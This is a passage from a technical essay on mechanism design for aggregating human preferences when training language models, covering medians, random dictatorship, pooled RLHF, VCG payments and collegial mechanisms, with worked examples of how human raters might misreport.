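Preferences could easily be lopsided enough for a majority vote to choose an option that does more harm than good overall. For example, most users might mildly prefer an assistant that readily answers questions about drug doses, while a few would be seriously harmed by it.

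For a single setting on a scale, adding fixed votes before taking the median can reduce the gap between the median and the mean. If 51 per cent of respondents want a caution setting of 0 on a scale from 0 to 10 and 49 per cent want 10, the mean is 4.9 but the median is 0. Adding fixed votes spaced evenly along the scale moves the median to 4.9. Caragiannis and colleagues show that, with very many respondents, the ordinary median misses the population mean by half the length of the scale in the worst case, while the median with evenly spaced votes misses it by a quarter. For example, if half the respondents want 0 and half want 5, evenly spaced votes give 5 when the mean is 2.5. They also prove that no strategyproof rule of Moulin's type has a better worst case. When ideals follow a bell curve, the ordinary median is already close to the mean, and it needs only about 57 per cent more respondents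 to be as accurate as the mean.

Fixed votes have a more limited effect on weights on a box, where only signs count. Adding them to the raters' weights for a feature only changes how many raters have to favour it. If the developer required three quarters of raters to agree before raising a feature, the population in the example would get −1 on everything, which all of them prefer. But the developer would have to choose that threshold without looking at how strongly these raters say they feel, or they would again have a reason to exaggerate.

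## Using lotteries and question-by-question votes

The median requires preferences that lie along a line or features that fill a box. A developer who can't assume either can leave part of the decision to chance. The simplest way is a random dictatorship, which draws one respondent with fixed probabilities and selects that person's favourite outcome.

Suppose 100 people rank different ways of answering questions about drug doses, and the developer draws one person with equal odds. Your ranking matters only if you are drawn, and then the developer uses the way you ranked first. Putting anything but your true favourite first can only hurt you. You don't need to know what the others reported or what the odds are, as long as your report can't change the odds.

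### Gibbard's theorem on lotteries

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out which rules are strategyproof among those that turn everyone's rankings into a probability for each outcome. With chance involved, it matters how much people like each outcome as well as how they rank them. Someone who ranks a, b, c might like b almost as much as a, or barely more than c. Gibbard counted a rule as strategyproof only if nobody could raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities their ranking was based on.

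Gibbard proved that any voting rule that can use chance and gives respondents no reason to misreport their rankings is a lottery over two kinds of rule. Unilateral rules use only one respondent's ranking, and duple rules allow only two outcomes to win.

One lottery over duple rules draws two replies at random and holds a majority vote between them. It is strategyproof, like any majority vote between two replies. In the earlier example with five raters, three ranked the replies a, b, c, d and two ranked them b, a, c, d. Reply a wins in three of the six possible pairs, b in two and c in one. So c wins one time in six, although all five raters prefer both a and b to it. A random dictatorship with equal odds picks a 60 per cent of the time, b 40 per cent and c never.

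Gibbard also showed that, with at least three outcomes, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that never pick an outcome when there is another that everyone prefers. If the rule must also treat all respondents alike, each must have the same chance of being chosen as dictator.

He called all the rules his theorem allows "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer likewise considers so much randomness unacceptable in many applications.

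A lottery has a different effect when a chatbot draws a new respondent for every conversation. If a town draws one ballot to make a single decision, an option that one resident in 100 wants has a 1 per cent chance of being chosen. A chatbot that draws a respondent for each of a million conversations will give a reply favoured by one respondent in 100 about 10,000 times. This may be fine if people disagree about tone, but not if the reply explains how to make a weapon, so the developer would have to rule out unacceptable replies before the draw.

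Lederer suggests relying less on chance when nearly everyone agrees. In one version, an outcome wins outright if all but k respondents rank it first, and otherwise the developer draws a respondent as before. Suppose k is 5 and, of 100 respondents, 94 want an answer with a warning, five want the assistant to refuse, and you want an answer without a warning. A refusal is your last choice. If you are honest, you get your favourite 1 per cent of the time and a refusal 5 per cent of the time. If you claim to want the warning, it wins outright. Honesty is still your best choice if you prefer your favourite to the warning at least five times as strongly as you prefer the warning to a refusal. So the rule is strategyproof only for people who prefer their favourite strongly enough.

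Gibbard's theorem assumes that nobody's ranking contains ties, but raters may like two replies equally. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that random dictatorship cannot be extended to rankings with ties and remain both strategyproof and efficient, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

### How much welfare a random dictatorship secures

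If no policy gives anyone negative utility, a random dictatorship with equal odds secures at least 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is now the number of respondents. Let πⱼ be respondent j's favourite policy and π* the policy with the highest welfare. If the developer draws j, then

W(πⱼ) ≥ Jⱼ(πⱼ)/k ≥ Jⱼ(π*)/k

The first step holds because the other respondents get at least zero, and the second because j likes πⱼ at least as much as π*. Averaging over everyone the developer might draw gives

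expected welfare ≥ (1/k) × (J₁(π*) + … + Jₖ(π*))/k = W(π*)/k

This matches the upper limit that Kleine Buening and colleagues found for strategyproof methods. A fixed dictatorship can't guarantee even this much unless everyone values their favourite about equally. The share can be close to zero if the dictator barely cares about the outcome and everyone else cares a lot.

The lottery does badly when people have different favourites but share a good second choice. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite reply, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and an eleventh reply is worth 0.99 to everyone. The lottery never picks the eleventh reply, so the average utility is 0.1. But in the earlier example where nine of ten raters agreed on b, the lottery's average utility is 0.909, compared with 0.1 for the fixed dictatorship.

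The 1/k guarantee fails if a policy can leave people with negative utility. Suppose nine people each gain 1 if an assistant answers a question about drug doses instead of refusing, while a tenth loses 10. Always refusing gives the group 0.5 more total utility than tossing a coin each time to decide whether to answer. A random dictatorship answers 90 per cent of the time and gives the group 0.4 less than the coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any odds the developer chooses, there are preferences under which the lottery achieves an arbitrarily small or negative share of the best possible welfare.

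The guarantee and this result differ partly because they use different zero points. If zero is each person's worst outcome instead of the coin toss, refusing is worth 10 to the group and the lottery is worth 9.1, or 91 per cent of the best. The shortfall is 0.9 with either zero point, so a percentage loss means little unless the baseline is stated. The experiments below use the coin toss as the baseline.

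### Measuring a model by its impact

Gibbard's theorem assumes that people may hold any ranking. Wojtowicz and colleagues look for strategyproof methods that work when preferences have more structure. In the first version of their paper, from August 2026, they wrote that misreporting was not yet a major issue for chatbots, but would probably become more pressing as algorithms make more consequential decisions.

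In their framework, each deployment question is a prompt with two possible replies, A and B, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of a reply's features. They summarise everything a model does in one list of numbers, its impact vector, with one number per feature:

impact = average over questions of (A's features − B's features) × (chance of A − 1/2)

A person's welfare is the sum over features of their weight on each feature times the model's impact on it. On a single question, if A is worth 2 more than B to someone, raising A's chance by 10 percentage points is worth 0.2 to them. Welfare is the average of these values over all questions. The person's weights are the same for every question, so they can be taken outside the average, which leaves the impact inside. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone, even if they answer individual questions differently.

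Suppose users ask two questions equally often. In the first, A has one more unit of detail than B, and in the second, A has one more unit of warmth. Carla's weights for detail and warmth are (3, 1), and Dan's are (−1, −3), so Carla prefers A and Dan prefers B both times. The table shows utilities relative to a coin toss.

| Policy | Detail question | Warmth question | Impact | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
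| Carla's favourite | A | A | (1/4, 1/4) | 1 | −1 |
| Dan's favourite | B | B | (−1/4, −1/4) | −1 | 1 |
| Random dictatorship, equal odds | A half the time | A half the time | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Highest total welfare | A | B | (1/4, −1/4) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Carla cares more about detail and Dan more about warmth, so both would be better off if Carla decided the detail question and Dan the warmth question. The lottery doesn't produce this deal. A rule that maximises reported welfare would, but Dan could then claim a weight of −4 for detail. The rule would give B on both questions, raising Dan's utility from 1/2 to 1 and lowering Carla's to −1. Gibbard proved that this problem is general. When people may hold any ranking of three or more outcomes, a strategyproof rule that always produces a deal everyone prefers, if there is one, must have a fixed dictator.

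### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a developer can settle every question by a separate vote without giving anyone a reason to lie. The only requirements are that an extra vote for a reply never makes that reply less likely to win and that a unanimous choice always wins. The voting rule can differ between questions, so a developer might use a simple majority for questions about tone and require three quarters for questions about drug doses.

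In the proof, a person's welfare is a sum over questions, and their vote on one question affects only that question. Voting for the reply they prefer either helps that reply win or makes no difference. Dan can't gain by claiming to hate detail, because the vote records only which reply he prefers.

A random dictatorship is the special case in which each reply's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes, with each vote weighted by the chance of drawing that voter. Everyone's expected welfare is the same whether the developer draws one person to decide every question or draws again for each question.

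The argument fails if people's preferred answer to one question depends on the answer to another. Suppose Dan wants an assistant to treat two political parties alike, whether it criticises both or neither. His best vote on the question about one party depends on how the vote about the other will go. Separate votes also miss deals like the one between Carla and Dan, as a majority vote on each feature can.

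### Replacing the lottery with one model

A developer could run a random dictatorship by training a separate model for each respondent and picking one at random for each conversation. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can usually replace the separate ones.

Suppose the lottery draws Carla with probability 3/4. It then gives A 75 per cent of the time on both questions. A model that picks replies with the Bradley-Terry formula also gives A 75 per cent of the time if its weights for detail and warmth are both log 3, or about 1.1. The model's impact is (1/8, 1/8), so Carla's utility is 1/2 and Dan's is −1/2, the same as their average utilities from the lottery.

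With more questions than features, the model usually can't match the lottery on every question, but it can still match the lottery's overall effect on welfare. Suppose warmth is the only feature, and A is warmer by one unit on the first question and by two on the second. The lottery gives A 75 per cent of the time on both. A model with a weight of about 0.67 on warmth gives A 66 per cent of the time on the first and 79 per cent on the second. Everyone's welfare is the same as under the lottery, because the higher chance of A on the second question, where the difference in warmth is twice as large, makes up for the lower chance on the first.

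Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exactly one set of weights produces each impact, with two exceptions. Weights on features that no question tests can vary without changing the impact, and no finite weights produce an impact at the very edge of what is possible. For example, if Carla and Dan both wanted A on the detail question, the lottery would always give A, but a model with finite weights could only come close to always giving it.

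### What the lottery would cost with real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real choices to estimate how much welfare a random dictatorship with equal odds would lose compared with the best policy. People had chosen between patients waiting for a kidney, recipients of donated food, groups of characters in trolley problems, and replies from language models. The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators in five countries, while the food data came from only 19 people connected with a food charity. To calculate the loss, the researchers fitted weights to each person's choices.

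| Choices | Average gap between majority and minority | How often the weights predicted unseen choices | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Language-model replies | 60 points | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 52 points | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 60.1% | 41.8% |

A gap of 60 points corresponds to a split of 80 to 20. The lottery loses less when more people agree, because it draws someone from the minority less often. If everyone felt equally strongly and every question split 80 to 20, the lottery would lose 40 per cent. The loss for language-model replies is smaller, probably because people agree more on the questions with the most at stake.

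The trolley figure is the least reliable, because the fitted weights predicted unseen choices only a little better than guessing. Errors in the weights can make people look more divided than they are, which would exaggerate the loss. The tests also measure only the loss from giving people no reason to misreport, and don't check whether people would actually be honest.

The lottery would leave some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than if the model tossed a coin, but so would ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare. When the researchers assumed that people choose almost without noise, the lottery spread welfare more evenly than the other two methods.

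They also tested a rule that maximises welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen minimum. It protects people who would otherwise lose out, but average welfare falls as the minimum rises, mostly because a few people are hard to satisfy. The rule isn't strategyproof, though the minimum can limit the damage from a lie. Suppose Dan falsely claims a weight of −4 for detail. Without a minimum, his utility rises from 1/2 to 1 and Carla's falls to −1. If both must do at least as well as with a coin toss, his rises only to 2/3 and hers falls only to 0.

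### Two findings about pooled RLHF

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that standard RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, can be strategyproof. This seems to contradict the finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that training on pooled comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, which raters can manipulate by ranking a rival to their favorite reply lower than they truly would.

Both results rely on the fitted scores predicting as many wins for each reply as it actually gets. The Borda result implies gaming when the system picks the highest-scoring reply. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead assume that the system samples, choosing A over B as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. They also assume that users' questions match the training questions and that raters always choose the reply they prefer. Pooled RLHF then has the same effect as picking a rater at random for each question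 and following that person's choice.

In the burying example, one of the two raters who preferred b reported b, c, d, a instead of b, a, c, d. Suppose b, a, c and d are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to that rater. If the system always gives the highest-scoring reply, the lie changes the outcome from a to b and raises the rater's utility from 2 to 3.

Now suppose the system samples its replies, and users' questions cover all six pairs of replies equally often. The lie still helps the rater when the choice is between a and b, because it raises b's chance of being chosen from about 40 to 57 per cent. But the system also chooses c and d over a more often, and the rater likes them less than a. Across all six pairs, the rater's average utility falls from about 2.23 to 2.13, so burying a now leaves the rater worse off.

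This protection depends on users' questions involving the other pairs too. If they only involved a choice between a and b, burying would cause no losses on the other pairs, and people would again gain from it.

Noise in raters' choices gives them a different reason to misreport, because they can exaggerate a slight preference by picking the same side every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that exaggerating always helps noisy raters, and that exaggerating more helps more. But if the system samples and the questions match, nobody gains by choosing the reply they like less. The data would then overstate how strongly people feel but still show correctly which replies they prefer. Raters who are naturally more decisive have less to gain by exaggerating.

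### Which finding fits deployed chatbots

Deployed chatbots are probably closer to the Borda case. They sample their replies, but the last stage of RLHF makes high-scoring replies much more common than their share of the votes. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply, the trained model matches the vote shares only when β is 1. With β at 10, as in the earlier examples, a 60 to 40 split among raters becomes about 98 to 2 in the model's replies. Developers rarely publish these settings for their current chatbots, so the comparison to Borda is inferred from the standard method rather than measured.

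The other two assumptions don't fit well either. Users ask things that no rater has seen, and a chatbot can write any reply instead of choosing between two. Raters are also inconsistent. In the kidney data, people changed their answer on 6.9 per cent of the questions they saw again, even though those questions had only five features to weigh.

Still, the penalty for drifting from the starting model means a chatbot doesn't follow a pure Borda count. A developer could get closer to the strategyproof case by training the model to match raters' vote shares on contested questions, using training questions as similar as possible to those users ask. If raters split 60 to 40, the chatbot would then give the less popular reply 40 per cent of the time.

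## Charging people for their influence on the outcome

Medians, lotteries and question-by-question votes all ignore how strongly people say they feel, or limit its effect, because anyone could exaggerate. A developer who can charge money can take strength of feeling into account, since exaggerating can then cost a respondent more than it gains them. The standard charge is the VCG payment, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each respondent puts a money value on every policy, and the developer picks the policy with the highest total. Each respondent then pays the amount by which their report reduced the total value for everyone else.

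Suppose three groups share a model and value three possible policies as follows.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Y wins with a total value of 12. Without group 1, Z would have won. Z is worth 9 to the other two groups together and Y is worth 8, so group 1 pays 1. Without group 2, X would have won. X is worth 9 to the other two groups and Y is worth 7, so group 2 pays 2. Group 3 pays nothing, because groups 1 and 2 get 9 from Y and couldn't have got more without group 3.

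Group 1 prefers X and can get it by claiming that X is worth 13. But the other two groups get nothing from X and could have had 9 from Z, so group 1 would then pay 9, and its net gain would fall from 3 to 0.

The payments give each respondent a menu of options with prices. Group 1 can have X for 9, Y for 1 or Z for nothing, and only the other groups' reports affect these prices. Given group 1's values, Y is its best buy.

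The general proof is short. Let v(p) be a respondent's true value for policy p, R(p) the total value that everyone else reports for it, and M the highest R of any policy. If the developer chooses p, the respondent pays M − R(p) and is left with

v(p) − (M − R(p)) = v(p) + R(p) − M

The respondent can't change M, so they do best when the developer picks the policy with the highest v(p) + R(p). The developer picks that policy if the respondent reports v honestly. This is true whatever the others report, so the mechanism is strategyproof. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give the same argument for auctions.

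The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because respondents now care about their bills as well as the policy. The developer also gets the policy with the highest total value, whereas a strategyproof method without payments may achieve only 1/k of that value.

### Groups that share a fine-tuned model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a company that fine-tunes one model for several paying groups, such as the departments of a firm or the hospitals in a city. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The company maximises the groups' total reward, weighted by group size, minus the usual penalty for differing from the starting model.

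Without payments, as Sun and colleagues prove, a group can always gain by undervaluing the reply it likes least, provided it places some value on every reply and likes some more than others. Their payment removes the incentive:

payment = (others' reward − penalty, for the model trained without the group) − (others' reward − penalty, for the model trained with it)

The formula has to include the penalty because the proof works only if each group's net gain rises and falls with the quantity the company maximises. The payment also deters groups from overstating their size, because a group of seven people that claims to be ten is in effect multiplying all its values by 10/7, which is a false report like any other.

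With the usual KL penalty, any other strategyproof payment differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. So the company can add a fixed fee but has little other freedom over prices.

In practice the company will measure rewards with some error. If the error for any reply is at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. Suppose each person's favourite reply is worth 1 to them and ε is 0.01. A group of 50 could then gain at most 1 in total, which may not be worth the effort of working out how to misreport.

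Training is the larger expense. To work out each group's payment, the company has to train another model without that group's report, so with five hospitals it would need six training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can use checkpoints saved during the main run in place of the extra models. This takes almost no extra computation, but a group's report affects those checkpoints, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be the group's best strategy. Alternatively, the company can train the extra models only briefly, which keeps honesty optimal but may make some payments negative, meaning the company owes those groups money.

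The researchers tested the payments with Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta. In one test, a group that wanted harmless replies shared a model with a group that wanted funny ones. In another, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their accuracy. To save computation, the researchers trained a model for each goal and blended the two in different proportions, and the mechanism then chose among the blends. One group tried inflating its size and exaggerating how much it differed from the other. Both lies got it a model it liked better, but once it had to pay, it did best in every case by reporting honestly. The groups were simulated and tried only these two kinds of lie, so the tests mainly confirm that the theory holds with real reward models.

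The method works only when the training goal is a sum over groups, so it doesn't extend to MaxMin-RLHF, whose goal depends only on the worst-off rater.

### Advertisers who pay to influence a reply

Advertisers already pay for influence, so they are an easier case. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to learn a musical instrument online. A company that sells lessons and another that sells instruments both want the reply to mention them. The platform wants a reply that advertisers value but that stays close to what its normal model would produce. The platform's objective is therefore the RLHF objective with advertisers' rewards in place of raters'.

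Ordinary VCG payments don't work here, because the proof that they make honesty the best strategy assumes that the developer finds the best outcome, and nobody can search every possible reply. If the developer settles for a merely good reply, an advertiser may gain by lying in a way that steers the search. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) describes the same difficulty in complex auctions.

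Soumalias and colleagues get round it by having a model write a shortlist of candidate replies. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, gives each candidate a probability that rises with its total reward to the advertisers and with how likely the normal model would be to write it. The best probabilities for a given shortlist are easy to calculate exactly, so honesty is optimal even if the shortlist is short and mediocre. With the pricing they recommend, an advertiser's charge works out as

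payment = τ × KL(probabilities with the advertiser, probabilities without it)

where τ sets how closely the platform sticks to its normal model. Advertisers therefore pay for how far they move the reply.

Suppose τ is 1 and the shortlist has two replies that would be equally likely without the advertiser. The advertiser values the reply that mentions it at 1 and the other at 0.

| Value the advertiser reports | Chance of a mention | Payment | Net gain |
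|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Soumalias and colleagues ran 1,250 simulations with Llama-2 7B and pairs of invented advertisers. Shortlists of 20 replies came close to their estimate of the ideal result, as long as the prompt that produced the candidates described the advertisers. On average, advertisers were better off even after paying. An advertiser that dislikes every candidate reply can still make a loss, but staying out would not help it if the shortlist were the same.

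### Labelers who report probabilities

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes charging the labelers. Each labeler divides 100 per cent between the candidate replies instead of picking one, and the developer combines these splits into a single one.

In their example of manipulation, one labeler gives reply A 60 per cent and reply B 40, while everyone else gives A 20 and B 80. The developer takes the lowest figure given to each reply, 20 for A and 40 for B, and rescales the two to add up to 100 per cent, so A gets a third. If the first labeler instead claims 87 per cent for A (exactly 13/15), the lowest figures become 20 for A and 13 for B, and A gets the 60 per cent that this labeler wanted.

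Park and colleagues assume that labelers are less happy the further the combined split is from their own opinion. The developer picks the split with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, and charges each labeler for the extra distance their report causes for the others. Suppose three labelers have opinions of 60, 20 and 20 per cent for A, and each one's unhappiness is worth $100 times the square of the gap between their opinion and the combined split. The best split is then the mean.

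| First labeler's report for A | Combined result | Unhappiness | Charge | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 33% | $7.11 | $3.56 | $10.67 |
| 100% | 47% | $1.78 | $14.22 | $16.00 |

The scheme depends heavily on its assumption about what labelers want. A labeler who gives A 60 per cent because they think it is slightly better might want the model to produce A every time. Distance from 60 per cent would then be the wrong measure of their unhappiness, and the charge would no longer make honest reporting their best choice. Park and colleagues tested other parts of their paper on summaries of Reddit posts, but they did not test the payments.

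### Learning values from comparisons

The payment schemes so far require respondents to state values or submit a reward model, but people usually find it easier to compare two options. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) estimates the values from comparisons. It studies a planner who divides a burden among respondents and pays them for bearing it, rather than charging them.

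The planner asks each person K questions of the form "would you rather do this or that?", choosing the pairs that reveal the most. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers separately, finds the allocation with the lowest estimated total cost, and calculates VCG payments from the same estimates. With high probability, nobody can gain more by lying than an amount of order

d × √(1/K)

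where d is the number of features that determine a person's costs. Asking four times as many questions halves the limit. The number of possible allocations doesn't affect it. An honest person could also lose up to this amount by taking part, because the planner may underestimate their costs.

If the planner repeats the exercise and learns as it goes, the total gain from lying over T rounds grows no faster than about T to the power 2/3. The upper limit on the average gain per round therefore halves each time the number of rounds increases eightfold.

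Kleine Buening and colleagues' median has a similar square-root guarantee without payments, but only if the features fill a box. The method with payments doesn't need that condition. Both methods assume that a weighted sum of features describes what people want.

Landolt and colleagues tested their method on a simulated electricity market, not on language models. Households adjusted their heating or cooling to help the grid, and the planner asked each one 1,000 questions. One household answered as though its costs were higher or lower than they were. The table shows the most it gained in any run by doing this instead of answering honestly, under VCG payments and under a rule that pays households their estimated costs.

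| Change in claimed cost ($ per kWh²) | Paid estimated cost | VCG payments |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

True costs ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so these were large misreports, yet they brought almost no gain under VCG payments. But few households would answer 1,000 questions about their heating, and chatbot replies differ in many more ways than heating schedules do.

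### When money is a poor measure of what people want

All these schemes subtract a payment from a value, which makes sense only if a dollar is worth the same to a respondent no matter how many they have already spent. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. A budget limit is enough to make this assumption false.

Suppose a group values X at 20, Y at 8 and Z at 0, but has only 6 to spend. The table shows two possible sets of totals from the other groups and the resulting prices.

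| Policy | Others' total, first case | Price | Others' total, second case | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Z | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the first case, the group can't afford X and wants Y, which it can get only by reporting a value for X less than 4 above its value for Y. In the second case, it can afford X, but gets it only by reporting a value for X more than 4 above its value for Y. No report is best in both cases, so the group has to guess what the others will report. In *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, Rothkopf (2007) recalls advising a bidder who valued a broadcasting spectrum licence at $85 million but could raise only $65 million.

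*Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) shows that charging people may not avoid the dictatorship result of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem if the extra amount someone would pay for one policy over another depends on the price. For example, someone might pay 5 more for X than for Y if Y were free, but only 2 more if Y already cost 100. If a mechanism must allow for every quasi-linear preference and even one preference like this, and there are three or more policies, the only way to give no one a reason to misreport is to let one person choose their favourite at fixed prices. The result covers mechanisms that use no chance, never pay respondents and never leave an honest person worse off than if they had got their worst policy for free.

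Still, if a hospital's bill is tiny compared with its budget, a dollar is worth about the same to it before and after paying, so the hospital probably gains little by lying. The problem is much more serious for people whose bills would make them cut back on other things.

### Whether the rich get more say

Suppose group 1 in the first example grows so rich that a dollar matters half as much to it as before. It cares about the policies just as much as it did, but the amounts it would pay for them double, to 18 for X and 8 for Y. X now wins by 18 to 16, because the mechanism measures how strongly people feel by how much they are willing to pay.

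A developer can correct for this by giving rich groups' reports less weight. If group 1's values count half as much, Y wins again. Group 1's payment must then double to 2 to keep honesty optimal, which is fair because a dollar matters half as much to that group. But the developer must know how much money matters to each group, and must choose the weights without using the groups' reports, because groups that could get a higher weight by claiming to be poor would have a new reason to lie.

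Giving everyone an equal number of tokens instead of money doesn't solve the problem. If unspent tokens are worthless, people lose nothing by spending them all, so the charge no longer deters exaggeration.

### Collusion and false names

Group 1 could also register as two groups that each claim to value X at 20. X would win with 40, and it would still win if either group were removed, so neither pays anything. Group 1's net gain rises from 3 to 9, while the total value of the outcome falls from 12 to 9. Two real groups that both liked X could agree to do the same.

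Ausubel and Milgrom describe an equivalent trick in an auction of two spectrum licences. One bidder will pay up to $2 billion for the pair, and two others will pay only up to half a billion each for a single licence. If the two small bidders each bid $2 billion, both win and neither pays anything. Ausubel and Milgrom show that such tricks fail when every bidder regards the items as substitutes. That result is little help when everyone has to share one policy, as group 1's trick shows.

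Colluders risk overpaying if a partner backs out. Suppose two groups each value X at 4.5 and agree to claim 20. If one then claims nothing, the other must pay 9, twice what X is worth to it. Identity checks also help. A developer serving five hospitals knows who they are and can ban side deals in their contracts, but one collecting votes online can't identify voters or ban side deals with much confidence.

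### Where the money goes

In the first example, the groups pay 3 in total. Returning this total in equal shares would give group 3 a reason to lie. By claiming that Z is worth 8 instead of 6, group 3 raises group 1's bill from 1 to 3 without changing the winner or its own bill. The total rises to 5, and group 3's refund rises from 1 to 1.67.

A refund is safe only if it doesn't depend on the report of the person who receives it. *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) credits Cavallo with returning as much as possible under this condition without paying out more than was collected. In the example, that amount is zero if refunds can't be negative. If group 1 had claimed that Z was worth 10, Z would have won and nobody would have owed anything, so there would have been no money for a refund. Since group 1's refund can't depend on its own report, it must be zero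 whatever group 1 reports. The same reasoning applies to groups 2 and 3.

Refunds can work better in simpler decisions, such as whether to pay for a single shared project. For these decisions, VCG payments with refunds are the only strategyproof way to always make the most valuable choice, according to *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023). *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026) proves that, with well-designed refunds, the share of welfare lost to payments shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows.

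A developer could keep the money instead, but then it would profit from inflating the bills. Inventing a fourth group that valued Z at 2 would raise group 1's bill to 3 without affecting the winner. Rothkopf warns about such fake bids. Giving the proceeds to a charity that none of the respondents cares about would remove most of the temptation.

When the planner pays the respondents, as in the electricity market, it may have to pay out more than it takes in. Rothkopf points out that claims about the mechanism's efficiency leave out the harm done by the taxes needed to cover such a deficit.

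### Who could be asked to pay

One objection to charging raters is that they expect to be paid. Park and colleagues reply that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or that a large developer could deduct it from raters' pay. Deductions, at least, are workable, because a developer could pay everyone a fixed fee and subtract the VCG charge. The fee doesn't depend on the report, so honesty would still be best. One rater among thousands would seldom change the outcome, so most deductions would be small or zero.

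But an honest contract rater with no stake in how the model behaves would value every policy at zero, so the developer would learn nothing from the rater's reports. VCG payments also don't reward anyone for reading the replies carefully, so developers have to pay for accuracy or effort in some other way.

Businesses that share a model are the most promising case. There are few of them, they have budgets and contracts, they already think in terms of money, and they would expect to pay for fine-tuning. Even so, they may not want to reveal what a policy is worth to them. Rothkopf describes a builder who wins a government contract by honestly bidding $100 million when the next bid is $150 million. The builder's banks, unions and subcontractors then know that it has $50 million to spare. A hospital might similarly worry that a developer who learns how much it values a policy will charge it a higher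 fixed fee next year.

Rothkopf knew of no full VCG process in real commerce in 2007, although Facebook later used one to sell advertisements. Advertisers make small, repeated payments for something they can value in dollars, whereas hospitals would make fewer, larger decisions whose effects on patients are hard to price.

Charging the public for influence over a widely used chatbot is much harder to defend. Someone at serious risk from its answers about drug doses might be able to offer only a few dollars for a safer policy, and the mechanism would record that as a weak preference. The developer could correct for wealth only by learning about millions of people's finances. People who refused to pay would still be subject to the policy the others chose.

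## Making a lie costly or barely worth telling

People gain from a misreport only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. VCG payments deter lies by charging money, which rules them out for most raters and most of the public. A developer can deter lies without charging money, for example by having people live with the choice they pretend to like, or by limiting how many questions they can say they care a lot about. A developer can also reduce the benefit of lying by giving each report less influence.

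### Learning from choices people have to live with

A rater who compares two replies for pay never has to use either of them, so picking the worse one costs nothing. Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning instead from actions that matter to the people who take them. They call such a mechanism collegial if people get a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions. A person's utility is then

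β × (value to them of their own action) + (expected value to them of what the system does later)

The weight β measures how much the person cares about the direct results of their action compared with the system's later behaviour. It is unrelated to the β that sets how strongly scores influence RLHF. Gibbard's theorems don't rule this out, because they assume people care only about the outcome they share.

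If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, acting against your own preference directly loses you at least 1, which counts for at least β, while the most you can gain from the system's later behaviour is M. So if β is greater than M, you never gain by lying, whatever the system does with the data and whatever anyone else does. If rewards needn't be whole numbers, β has to exceed M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between someone's best action and their next best.

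M has to cover the whole demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues define it as the most a single step can earn, but a lie might improve every step the system takes. In a task with 40 steps, β would therefore have to be more than 40 times the single-step maximum.

The delivery robot from the earlier test shows what happens when γ is tiny. One person walked on quiet streets for 4 minutes. Another wanted the robot to spend 6 minutes there, and walked for 8 to raise the average to 6. Suppose the second person also cares how long their own walk spends on quiet streets, and their discomfort is the square of the gap from 6 minutes, both for their walk and for the robot's. They then do best by exaggerating by 2/(4β + 1) minutes. This falls from 2 minutes when β is 0 to 24 seconds when β is 1 and 3 seconds when β is 10, but it never reaches zero, because a very small exaggeration adds almost no discomfort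 to their own walk. If people could walk only whole minutes on quiet streets, the second person would be honest whenever β was above 0.75.

### The voting example

Fickinger and colleagues also worked out how much a modest β helps. Each of three people votes for one of three options. The option with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties. Each person's utilities for the options, labeled a, b and c from best to worst, add up to 1.

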